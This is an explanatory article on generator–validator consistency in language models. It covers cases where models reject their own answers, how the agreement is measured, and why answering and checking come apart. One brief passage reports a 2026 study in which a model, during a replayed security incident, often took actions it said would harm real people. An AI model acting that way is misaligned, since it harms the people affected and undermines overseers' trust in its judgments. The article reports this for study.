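# Generator–validator consistency fine-tuning in language models

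## What does it mean for a model to reject its own answer?

Generator–validator consistency fine-tuning trains a language model on its own outputs so that its answers match its later judgments of them. Mismatches occur even in simple arithmetic. In September 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" and then "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported this exchange in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* and proposed the training method as a remedy.

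A single exchange could be a fluke, but the same researchers also tested GPT-4, one of the strongest models that year, on five kinds of task, from arithmetic to rewriting a sentence in another style. Its judgment matched its answer about 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

### How one model comes to give both answers

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In sampling, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. After "what is 7+8", the model might give almost all the probability to "15" and a little to "16", so the same question can occasionally get a different answer. After "7+8=15, True or False", it divides the probability mainly between "True" and "False". Both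 sets of probabilities come from the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, but nothing in the sampling procedure makes the answer to one prompt consistent with the answer to the other.

Ordinary training does not force a fit either. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. In its supervised form, a developer picks prompts $x$ with desired outputs $y$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make

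$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

as large as possible, which means making the chosen outputs more probable after their prompts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, object that such training scores each pair by itself. If the data contain "15" for one prompt and "True" for the other, training raises the probability of both, but no term in the sum compares them. Consistency fine-tuning keeps this objective and gets its effect from which outputs it lets into the data.

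Li and colleagues call the model a *generator* when it is prompted for an answer and a *validator* when it is prompted to judge whether a given answer is correct. Both are the same model with the same weights. The validator prompt is normally a fresh query that contains the question and a proposed answer, with no indication of who proposed it. "Rejecting its own answer" therefore describes the result from the perspective of someone who has run both prompts. The model has output "False" after text that includes its earlier answer, which doesn't necessarily mean it changed its mind.

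In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether the text it had written was a true example. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in about 1.5% of cases and GPT-4o in about 32%. In another test, Anthropic's Claude wrote a question about how two people at a family reunion are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that they would be third cousins, which is correct because their great-grandfathers were brothers. When given its own question and answer to grade, Claude rejected the answer.

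Later models still reject their own answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on twelve kinds of paired query. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to write one example of a concept and then confirm it, but only 0.60 when they had to list several. Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line of a soccer field as an example of a concept, listed attributes for it (clearly marked, often observed, strategically important), and then denied that the example had all of them. Random sampling explains little of this inconsistency. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 92% of the runs gave the usual outcome for that test.

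A similar gap appears when models are asked to check the question instead of their answer. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, planted contradictions in tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately, and told six models to return no figure if the facts did not settle one. The four models that were most accurate on sound cases still gave the original case's figure for 63–76% of the contradictory versions. When asked only to check the facts, the same four flagged 75–83% of the same contradictions.

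### Four outcomes, two of them consistent

An answer is right or wrong, and the validator accepts it or rejects it. With the sum 7+8 the combinations are these:

| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator right ("15")** | Consistent: both sides right | Disagreement: the validator is wrong |
| **Generator wrong ("16")** | Consistent: both sides wrong | Disagreement: the generator is wrong |

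ChatGPT's exchange belongs in the top right cell, as does an example from *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025). When the small open model Gemma-2-2B is prompted to complete "Olives are a kind of", its most probable next word is "fruit", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The same model also shows the opposite mismatch. It prefers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" is a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". The table has no cell for this second mismatch because it covers only answers that the generator actually gave.

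Generator–validator consistency, or GV-consistency, is the share of cases in which a model, acting as validator, agrees with the answer it gave as generator. Neither agreement nor disagreement shows whether the answer is correct. A model that wrongly answers "16" and then rejects that answer has usefully caught its own mistake but lowered its consistency, whereas confirming the answer would count as consistent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent when generator and validator are both wrong.

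When an answer is clearly right or wrong, disagreement between the generator and the validator means that exactly one of them is mistaken, but it doesn't show which. If they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that the answer is correct.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden kind matters in practice. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the agreement scores of ten models with how often each model repeated physician-confirmed medical errors, and found that the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the errors. Within a single model, however, higher agreement on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes on it, and the comparison is observational, so it does not show that agreement causes the errors. Still, the result suggests that choosing the more consistent model may not be a good way to choose the safer one.

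### Disagreement is not the accuracy gap

People often say that language models are better at checking answers than at producing them. This claim is about the *accuracy gap*, which is how often the validator judges correctly minus how often the generator answers correctly. The accuracy gap is easy to confuse with disagreement between the validator and the generator.

Take a model that answers 100 questions and then judges each of its answers. Suppose that it gets 70 answers right and also judges 70 answers correctly. The accuracy gap is zero. How often the two sides disagree depends on where the mistakes fall:

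| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the same questions | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mistakes on different questions | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60% |

In the upper row, the validator misjudges only the 30 answers that the generator got wrong, so it accepts every answer and the model never contradicts itself. In the lower row, the validator rejects all 30 wrong answers but also 30 right ones. The generator and validator are each as accurate as before, yet the model now rejects most of its own answers. If their mistakes were independent, the validator would reject 42% of the answers.

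The arithmetic behind this is short. Write $RR$ for the share of answers that are right but rejected and $WR$ for the share that are wrong and rejected. When the validator judges the model's own answers,

$$\text{accuracy gap} = WR - RR, \qquad \text{disagreement} = WR + RR.$$

The accuracy gap is the difference between the rates of the two kinds of rejection, while disagreement is their sum. Disagreement is therefore at least as large as the gap, but it can be high even when the gap is zero.

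A validator can also produce a large gap without examining any answers. If the generator gets only 10% of hard questions right, a validator that rejects every answer is correct 90% of the time, a gap of 80 points. To correct for this, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract the accuracy the validator could have reached by always giving the likelier verdict. If 90% of the candidate answers are wrong, or 90% are right, only accuracy above 90% counts.

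The literature uses nearly the same terms for both quantities. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues use "generator-validator gap" for disagreement, the discrepancy between a model's answer and its own verification of that answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, use the same phrase for the accuracy gap. On 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, they found that from weaker to stronger models, accuracy at checking answers rose faster than accuracy at answering. But each model judged the answers of *other* models, so the result cannot show whether any model contradicts itself. Davidson and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for the accuracy gap, and complain that the term already covers several distinct phenomena. Below, "disagreement" means a contradiction between a model's answer and its own verdict on it, and "accuracy gap" means the difference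 in accuracy between checking and answering.

"Self-consistency" also has more than one meaning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) uses it to mean sampling many lines of reasoning for one question and keeping the most common final answer. Other researchers test whether a model gives the same answer to reworded versions of a question. Both methods compare the generator's answers with each other, without using a validator.

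### Why it matters for honesty

A speaker is honest when their statements match what they hold true. Applying this definition to a language model requires some way to find out what the model holds true, and the obvious way is to ask it. This method fails when the model's answers disagree. If a model answers "15" to "what is 7+8" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False", an observer who used only one of the prompts would form a definite view of what the model holds true, and the other prompt would have led them to the opposite view.

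Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built the test for lying described in *The MASK Benchmark*. They count a model as lying when, under pressure, it states something that contradicts its belief, so they first have to establish what it believes. They ask about the matter three times in neutral terms and, if it is a yes-or-no matter, add two indirect questions. They credit the model with a belief only if its replies are consistent. If the replies conflict, they record "no belief" and do not count the case as a lie. The test also separates honesty from accuracy, which changes how the four outcomes can be read. A model that answers "16" and stands by it is inaccurate but may well be honest. If a model answers "15" and then rejects it, its first answer is correct, but there is no settled belief by which to call that answer honest.

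When the generator and validator disagree, one of them could take precedence. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, interpret the validator's probability as the model's "belief" that an answer is correct. This is reasonable because many questions have several right answers, and a generator has to choose among them. The generator's low probability for "oganesson" as an example of a noble gas may only mean that "helium" comes up more often. But 7+8 has one right answer, and in that example the validator was wrong. Rodriguez et al. acknowledge that language models do not have an internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem, and they treat the validator's output as a useful approximation.

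ChatGPT plausibly computed 7 + 8 correctly and erred only because of the true-or-false format, but this explanation is plausible because everyone already knows the sum. When nobody has checked the answer to a question, an observer has two contradictory outputs from the same weights and can't tell from the contradiction alone which one is wrong.

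## How is the disagreement measured, and what can fool the measure?

Measuring disagreement takes no answer key, only the model's answer and its verdict. Li and colleagues begin with the simplest definition, the share of answers that the validator accepts. Let $x$ be a task input, such as a sum. A template turns it into the generator prompt, and the model replies with an answer $g(x)$. Another template combines $x$ and $g(x)$ into the validator prompt, and the model replies with a verdict $v(x, g(x))$, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". An item is consistent if the verdict is "yes":

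$$c = \mathbb{1}[\,v(x, g(x)) = 1\,]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. GV-consistency on a task is the average of $c$ over the task's items.

### A validator that always says yes

A validator that always outputs "yes" scores 100% under this definition. It would accept both "15" and "16" as answers to 7+8, and the score would not show this failure.

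Even a partial lean toward "yes" distorts the result. If a generator gets 70% of questions right, a validator that accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones accepts 66% of the answers overall, so it scores 66%. A validator that accepts 95% of answers, whether or not they are right, scores 95%. The simple definition therefore gives the worse validator a much higher score.

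Something like this seems to happen in real models. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues applied the simple definition to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model accepted 3.3% of its own answers at first and 100% after consistency fine-tuning. Its generator also improved, but the paper's ranking score implies that the dataset's answer was the generator's first choice on at most 64% of the questions. The validator was therefore almost certainly accepting many wrong answers.

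A validator can also be especially lenient toward its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as validators on questions about medical images and looked only at wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the validator had produced it, after adjusting for how permissive each validator was in general and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. A validator that accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The simple score counts all these acceptances as agreement.

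### Two repairs

Li and colleagues close the loophole by making the consistent verdict unpredictable. In one version, chance decides what the generator prompt requests. A random variable $r$ takes the value 1 or −1 with equal probability. If $r = 1$, the prompt requests a correct answer, and if $r = -1$, it requests an incorrect one. The validator prompt contains the answer but not $r$, and the item is consistent if the verdict matches the request:

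$$c = \mathbb{1}[\,r = v(x, g(x, r))\,]$$

One arithmetic item is "What is 89541 − 9374?" For this task, the model gets a single generator prompt for one correct and one incorrect answer, and it writes 80167 and 98815. The validator prompt contains 80167 if $r = 1$, where the consistent verdict is "True", or 98815 if $r = -1$, where it is "False". A validator that always outputs "True" is therefore consistent on 80167 but not on 98815.

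In the other version, the validator prompt offers two options and chance decides their order. Now $r = 1$ means that the consistent choice stands at A, and $r = -1$ means that it stands at B. Choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1:

$$c = \mathbb{1}[\,r = v(x, g(x), r)\,]$$

The $r$ appears in $v$ only because the order of the options is part of the prompt. In a style-transfer item, the input is "The economy is bad" and the generator prompt asks for a more humorous version. The model writes that the economy is so bad that people could light a fire with a dollar bill. The validator prompt then gives both sentences and asks which is more humorous. The consistent reply is whichever letter, "A" or "B", labels the rewrite.

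In both versions, a validator whose output is unrelated to $r$ will match it 50% of the time by chance, whether it always outputs "True", always outputs A, or answers at random. A score of 75% is therefore only halfway from chance to perfect consistency.

### What the repaired score tests

The repaired score measures whether the validator can recover the request from the answer. This is close to measuring whether a model would reject an answer it gave in ordinary use, but the two measures can give different results.

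People rarely ask for wrong answers, so only the items with $r = 1$ resemble ordinary use. When both kinds of request are equally common,

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[P(\text{accepts} \mid r = 1) + P(\text{rejects} \mid r = -1)\big].$$

GPT-4 scored 75.6% for consistency on arithmetic in 2023. A validator would get that score if it accepted every answer offered as correct and rejected 51.2% of those offered as incorrect, or if it accepted 51.2% of the first group and rejected all of the second. The average therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 rejected none of the answers it had offered as correct or nearly half of them.

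An item can also count as inconsistent when the generator and validator don't contradict each other. If the prompt requests a wrong answer but the model mistakenly writes the right one, a validator that correctly accepts the answer still makes the item count as inconsistent. Li and colleagues had a related problem with harmful questions, where the generator prompt requests either a harmless or a harmful reply. OpenAI's GPT models gave the same stock reply every time. A validator can't recover $r$ from such a reply, so the researchers left those scores out.

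Other items are too easy. The incorrect answer 98815 is larger than 89541, the number the subtraction starts from, so a validator could reject it without doing the subtraction. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Because the model writes its own wrong answers, the difficulty of its test depends on how plausible those answers are.

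The more basic limitation is that neither formula includes the true answer. A generator that replies "0" to every request for a correct answer and "1" to every request for an incorrect one would score 100% with a validator that accepts "0" and rejects "1", even though neither does any arithmetic. Randomisation rules out a validator that ignores the answer, but not a generator and a validator that share a convention or a mistake.

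Another weakness of the two-option version is that it only tests which answer the validator prefers. For a trivia question about Bruce Willis's real first name, the generator gives "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. A validator that picks "Walter" counts as consistent, but it might still answer "No" if asked directly whether his name is Walter. Similarly, a validator can pick a rewrite as funnier than "The economy is bad" even if the rewrite isn't funny.

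### Six tasks and the scores of June 2023

Li and colleagues randomised the request in three tasks: arithmetic, harmful questions and a puzzle they call plan arithmetic. A puzzle item gives an identity such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and asks the model to change one number on the left so that the total becomes 52. (Changing the 4 to a 1 works.)

They randomised the order of options in the other three tasks: trivia questions, style transfer and prompt prioritization. Prompt prioritization gives the model a persona and a conflicting instruction, such as an advocate of gun control who has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The persona is supposed to take precedence. The validator prompt then asks which of two personas is more likely to have written the text.

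The researchers tested three OpenAI models and Alpaca-30B, an open model, in June 2023. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Random element | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Request | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | Request | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | Request | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Prompt prioritization | Order | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
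| Trivia questions | Order | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | Order | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| **Average** | | **79.1** | **77.0** | **75.8** | **59.9** |

Consistency varies much more from task to task than the average does from one OpenAI model to another. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on trivia but close to chance on prompt prioritization, which is why it had the lowest average of the three. Without that task, GPT-4 would have averaged 81.8%, ahead of text-davinci-003 at 79.3% and GPT-3.5 at 79.0%.

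A low score on prompt prioritization can mean that a model failed to follow instructions without contradicting itself. In the researchers' gun-control example, the generator's text defends the right to bear arms, and the validator correctly attributes it to an advocate of the Second Amendment. The item fails because the generator followed the task instead of the persona.

Alpaca-30B was within four points of chance on four of the six tasks, but its scores depended heavily on the prompts. In a later experiment, prompts with worked reasoning steps raised the same model's consistency on plan arithmetic from 50.2% to 71.2% before any fine-tuning. A GV-consistency score therefore describes a model together with a particular pair of prompts, and quoting it for the model alone is a little misleading.

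### Scores for newer models

The 2023 figures are out of date, and later researchers have used different tests, so there is no single series of results from GPT-4 to the present.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* also uses both right and wrong items. Each of the nine models wrote five true and five false instances of 32 concepts, from the haiku to Nash equilibrium. The "incoherence" score is twice the rate of mismatches, so 0 means no mismatches and 1 means chance. The average was 0.22, or mismatches in about 11% of cases. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than chance.

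Low incoherence did not guarantee good examples. Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, had an incoherence score of only 0.06 on game theory. But in a separate task, where it had to produce game-theory examples that met given constraints, it failed on every concept it had defined correctly. The sample contained at most nine examples.

The same researchers also tried a harder test. Each model wrote new questions related to one that it had answered correctly, answered them, added a subtle error to a copy of each answer, and graded both versions. The ranking of the models changed almost beyond recognition:

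| Model | Own instances of a concept | Own answers, with and without a subtle error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

On both tests, a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. Claude 3.5 ranked second worst of the nine models on the first test and best on the second, while Gemini 2.0 ranked third best on the first and worst on the second. The rankings probably differ partly because a subtle error is harder to spot than a bad haiku. A claim that one model is more self-consistent than another means little unless it names the test.

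The more recent tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig covered 491 concepts, with 3,951 items in all. The tests have different numbers of possible replies, so the researchers rescaled each raw score $C$ by the score $p$ that chance would give:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

GPT-4's average of 75.8% in 2023 would be 0.52 on this scale. The comparison is only a rough guide to size, because the tasks are different. In the tests below, a model wrote examples or attributes of a concept and then judged them:

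| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Mistral Large | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid example | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| One invalid example | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.44 | 0.67 |
| List of true attributes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| List of wrong attributes | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| List of true examples | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
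| Example has a property | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.2 was not more consistent than GPT-5.1 on most of these tests, so there is no sign here that disagreement disappears as models improve. But the individual figures are imprecise, so small differences between models mean little. For example, the 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.5 has a standard error of 0.19.

The gap between valid and invalid examples is more informative. Models were better at recognizing valid examples (0.89) than invalid ones (0.67), and Mistral Large fell well below chance on the invalid ones. This may be because models tend to accept things as examples, which raises their score on valid examples and lowers it on invalid ones. The correction for chance doesn't remove this bias, because it compares the validator with a coin flip rather than with a validator that always says "yes", so the two scores need to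 be read together.

Some of their other tests catch contradictions without asking the model whether its answer was right. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right choice. It then answers the rewritten question in a fresh query, and sometimes picks a different option.

Davidson and colleagues tested still newer models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, but they measured the accuracy gap, so their results do not update these figures.

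### Comparing the strength of preferences

A yes-or-no score treats a validator that gives "yes" a probability of 51% the same as one that gives it 99%. It also covers only the answers the generator wrote, so it would usually miss Gemma-2-2B's mismatch over poodles.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure in *RankAlign*. They take a set of candidate answers, including some the model is unlikely to write, and compute two scores for each. Both scores are log-odds, defined for a probability p as the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

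Let $z$ be the subject of the question, such as "poodle", and $y$ a candidate answer, such as "mammal". The generator prompt $G(z)$ might be "A poodle is a kind of", and the validator prompt $V(z, y)$ "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The generator's score is

$$l_G(z, y) = \log \frac{p(A \mid G(z))}{1 - p(A \mid G(z))},$$

where $A$ is the first token of the answer. The validator's score is

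$$l_V(z, y) = \log \frac{\sum_i p(Y_i \mid V(z, y))}{\sum_i p(N_i \mid V(z, y))},$$

where the $Y_i$ are the ways of writing "yes", with or without a capital or a leading space, and the $N_i$ are the same for "no". Nearly all the probability falls on these tokens, so the ratio is close to ordinary odds.

The measure is the Pearson correlation between $l_G$ and $l_V$ over all candidates. It is 1 if the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. A validator that gave every candidate the same "yes" score would have no variation to correlate, so the always-yes trick fails here too.

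A high correlation between generator and validator scores can still come from accuracy alone. If both usually score right answers above wrong ones, right answers cluster at high values of both scores and wrong answers at low values. The overall correlation can then be high even if the scores are unrelated within each cluster. Suppose half the candidate answers are right, and both scores average 2 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The overall correlation is then $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, although it is zero within each cluster.

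For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues also compute the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. For Gemma-2-2B on category questions like the one about poodles, it was 0.76 over all candidates, but 0.55 among the right answers and 0.45 among the wrong ones. On a task about replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym, it was 0.58 overall, 0.33 among the right answers and 0.37 among the wrong ones. TriviaQA supplies only right answers, and the correlation among them was 0.19, so the generator's confidence predicted the validator's poorly.

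Newer and larger models also show low correlations on harder tasks. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for Gemma-2-9B on following detailed instructions and 0.34 for Gemma-4-31B on writing Python functions. These numbers are not comparable with those from 2025, because the paper uses the probability of the whole answer instead of its first token and averages the correlation over prompts instead of pooling all candidates.

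Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the generator's score, because short, generic text that stays close to the prompt is more probable whether or not it is correct. For example, one prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with too few placeholders got a higher generator score than one that followed the instruction, though only the second passed validation. Over all the candidate emails, the correlation between generator and validator scores was −0.24. When the generator's score was adjusted for how common a string is, the average correlation on this task rose from 0.16 to 0.44 without any training.

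The correlation and the yes-or-no score can also change independently. After consistency fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B accepted 99.9% of its own TriviaQA answers, up from 80.9%, while the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. On the synonym task, acceptance rose from 41.5% to 93.4% and the correlation fell slightly. Anyone who looked only at the yes-or-no score would conclude that training had nearly eliminated the disagreement.

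The correlation alone can also mislead. Subtracting the same amount from every validator score leaves the correlation unchanged, even if it turns every "yes" into a "no". Something close to this happened when Rodriguez and colleagues trained the validator of a version of Llama-3.2-3B to rank answers as its generator did. On TriviaQA, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.65, but the validator went from accepting 64.3% of correct answers to accepting none.

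## Why do answering and checking come apart?

Ignorance alone can explain some of the disagreement between a model's answers and its checks. Suppose a model has learned 40% of the facts in a test and guesses at the rest. As a generator, it gets 40% of the questions right. As a validator, it accepts those answers and guesses at random about the other 60%, so it rejects 30% of its own answers. The model has the same knowledge in both roles, and it rejects these answers only because its two sets of guesses don't match.

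ChatGPT gave the right sum for 7+8 and then rejected it. Guessing doesn't explain this well, and researchers have proposed several other causes, some of which favour the validator and some the generator.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

People often recognize names they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues point to psychological theories that treat recall and recognition as related but partly separate processes. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, draw a similar comparison with children. Infants of six to nine months look toward objects that someone names, well before they can say the names. But speaking is hard for children partly because they have to plan the movements of speech, which a language model doesn't have to do, so the comparison alone explains little about models.

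The number of options is a more promising cause. As Rodriguez and colleagues note, a generator has to choose one answer from a combinatorially large set, while a validator chooses from a very small one. The generator also has to get every token right. If a name takes five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it writes the whole name correctly 59% of the time. The validator only has to read the finished name and output "True" or "False".

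A validator can also work with less information than a generator needs. Someone who remembers only that a basketball team scored more than 100 points can reject a score of 92 but can't state the actual score. Davidson and colleagues cite a parallel result from statistical learning theory, that it is generally easier to learn the boundary between two classes than the full distribution of the data. All this predicts that validators will reject some wrong answers, but not that they will reject right ones.

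### An unlucky draw

Sampling can create a contradiction even when both prompts favour the same answer. Suppose the generator usually answers "15" for 7+8 but this time samples "16". A validator that rejects "16" contradicts this sample but is consistent with the generator's usual answer.

Hu and Frank point out that sampling from a model can miss distinctions already present in its probabilities. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the fixed-choice version, a model passes if it gives the right answer a higher average probability per token than the tempting one. It can pass even if both answers are improbable and it would normally write something else. Researchers who study hidden knowledge look for extreme cases, in which a model rates an answer as correct but almost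 never writes it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig mostly got the same results when they repeated their consistency tests, so random sampling probably explains only a small part of the disagreement in recent models.

### Prompts that draw on different abilities

A language model spends most of its training continuing text, such as "A poodle is a kind of". A validator prompt instead asks a question about a statement, which is a different task. Hu and Frank measured how much worse models perform when asked such questions, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they compared the probability of a passage's last word given only the preceding text with its probability when a prompt asked which word was most likely to come next. In another, they checked whether the model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than the same sentence with "chairs", and then asked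 it which sentence was more grammatical.

Reading the probabilities directly generally gave better results than asking the question. The advantage was smaller in larger models, although for grammar this trend was only just significant (p = 0.046). It also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained. The researchers similarly found that fixed choices gave better results than free answers on number puzzles, especially in small models.

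According to these results, having few options helps a validator, but having to interpret a question about a text hinders it, especially in small models. This difficulty could explain why Gemma-2-2B completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" and then denies that olives are fruit. Later training can widen the gap between answering and checking, for instance when reinforcement learning improves only a model's answers.

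Evidence also comes from inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each adding information to what earlier layers computed. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced how four small models judge short arithmetic solutions, such as one that says 5+8=13 but concludes that Jane has 16 apples. They looked for the internal connections behind these verdicts by estimating how the verdict on a correct solution would change if a connection instead carried values from an incorrect solution. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdicts.

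Many of the important components compared the numbers in the text with each other instead of working out the sum. They were in the lower and middle layers, but the models computed sums mainly in higher layers, so the verdict was largely settled before the sum was available. When the researchers fed activity from higher layers back into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors, which is good evidence that the order of processing caused the problem.

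If a solution says 5+8=16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, a validator that only checks whether the two numbers match would accept it. This mechanism can therefore make the generator and validator agree on a wrong answer, as well as make them disagree. The study covered only sums of single-digit numbers, and the models gave their verdicts immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can redo the sum before it judges.

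A similar gap can appear between a model's actions and its judgments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The model often did things that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

### An experiment with invented facts

None of this evidence shows when the two abilities separate during training. Davidson and colleagues tested that directly in May 2026. They distinguish three kinds of accuracy gap:

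- **Factual:** a model may recognize that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital.
- **Computational:** finding a solution can take far more work than checking one, as with a large Sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, though nobody has proved it.
- **Aesthetic:** a reader can recognize great prose without being able to write it, and a model may prefer a stronger model's text to its own.

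The researchers chose facts because they could trace each one to particular training sentences and mark the answers right or wrong. They invented the facts because nobody knows how often a real one appeared in a model's original training data. They wrote 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used ten paraphrases of each fact, for a total of 1,500 sentences.

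They fine-tuned two models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences, one with 3–4 billion parameters and one with 11–14 billion. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They also tested whether it rejected false pairings, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. The training data contained only statements, no questions. To offset a tendency to answer "yes", they asked each checking question in two forms, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect.

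All eight models learned to check the facts before they could state them. For part of the training, a model could check well above chance while almost never giving the right answer. This gap usually closed with more training, although Phi-4 Mini kept a gap throughout. The gap didn't show in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

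Checking also held up better when the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to check them declined more slowly and then plateaued. The plateau was higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

In the last phase, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact in all its paraphrases and continued training. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to check them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new data included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often lack one too. For example, a report may name a new officeholder without mentioning the previous one.

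The models may have been able to check early because they learned an association between the names before they learned what the sentence meant. Every training sentence named both the drug and the disease, so a model could accept the right pairing and reject malaria just by registering which names had appeared together. To answer, it had to produce one name from the other. This interpretation fits the idea that recognition needs less than recall, and it would also explain why the models accepted both versions of a changed fact.

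The researchers supplied the answers to be checked, so the experiment measured the accuracy gap, not disagreement. Still, it suggests when disagreement should appear. Early in training, a model may name the wrong cure and then reject it. After an update, it gives the new cure and accepts it, so its GV-consistency is perfect even though it also accepts the old cure.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

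Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of commercial models, so they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts that receive different amounts of coverage. They used closing prices of the S&P 500 index, final scores of NBA games, and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. For the checking questions, they made false versions by changing a price by up to 2%, a team's score by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five main Mega Millions numbers.

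The results followed the same pattern as the experiment. For old and little-reported facts, the models could neither answer nor check. With more coverage, they could check answers but often couldn't produce them, and with still more, they could do both. Stock prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

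Averages over the three kinds of fact are harder to interpret. All figures in this table are percentages, and the last column is the checking score of a hypothetical model that checks correctly whatever it can state and guesses at the rest:

| Model | States the fact | Accepts right version | Rejects wrong version | Checking score | Checking score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 72.5 |
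| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 65 |
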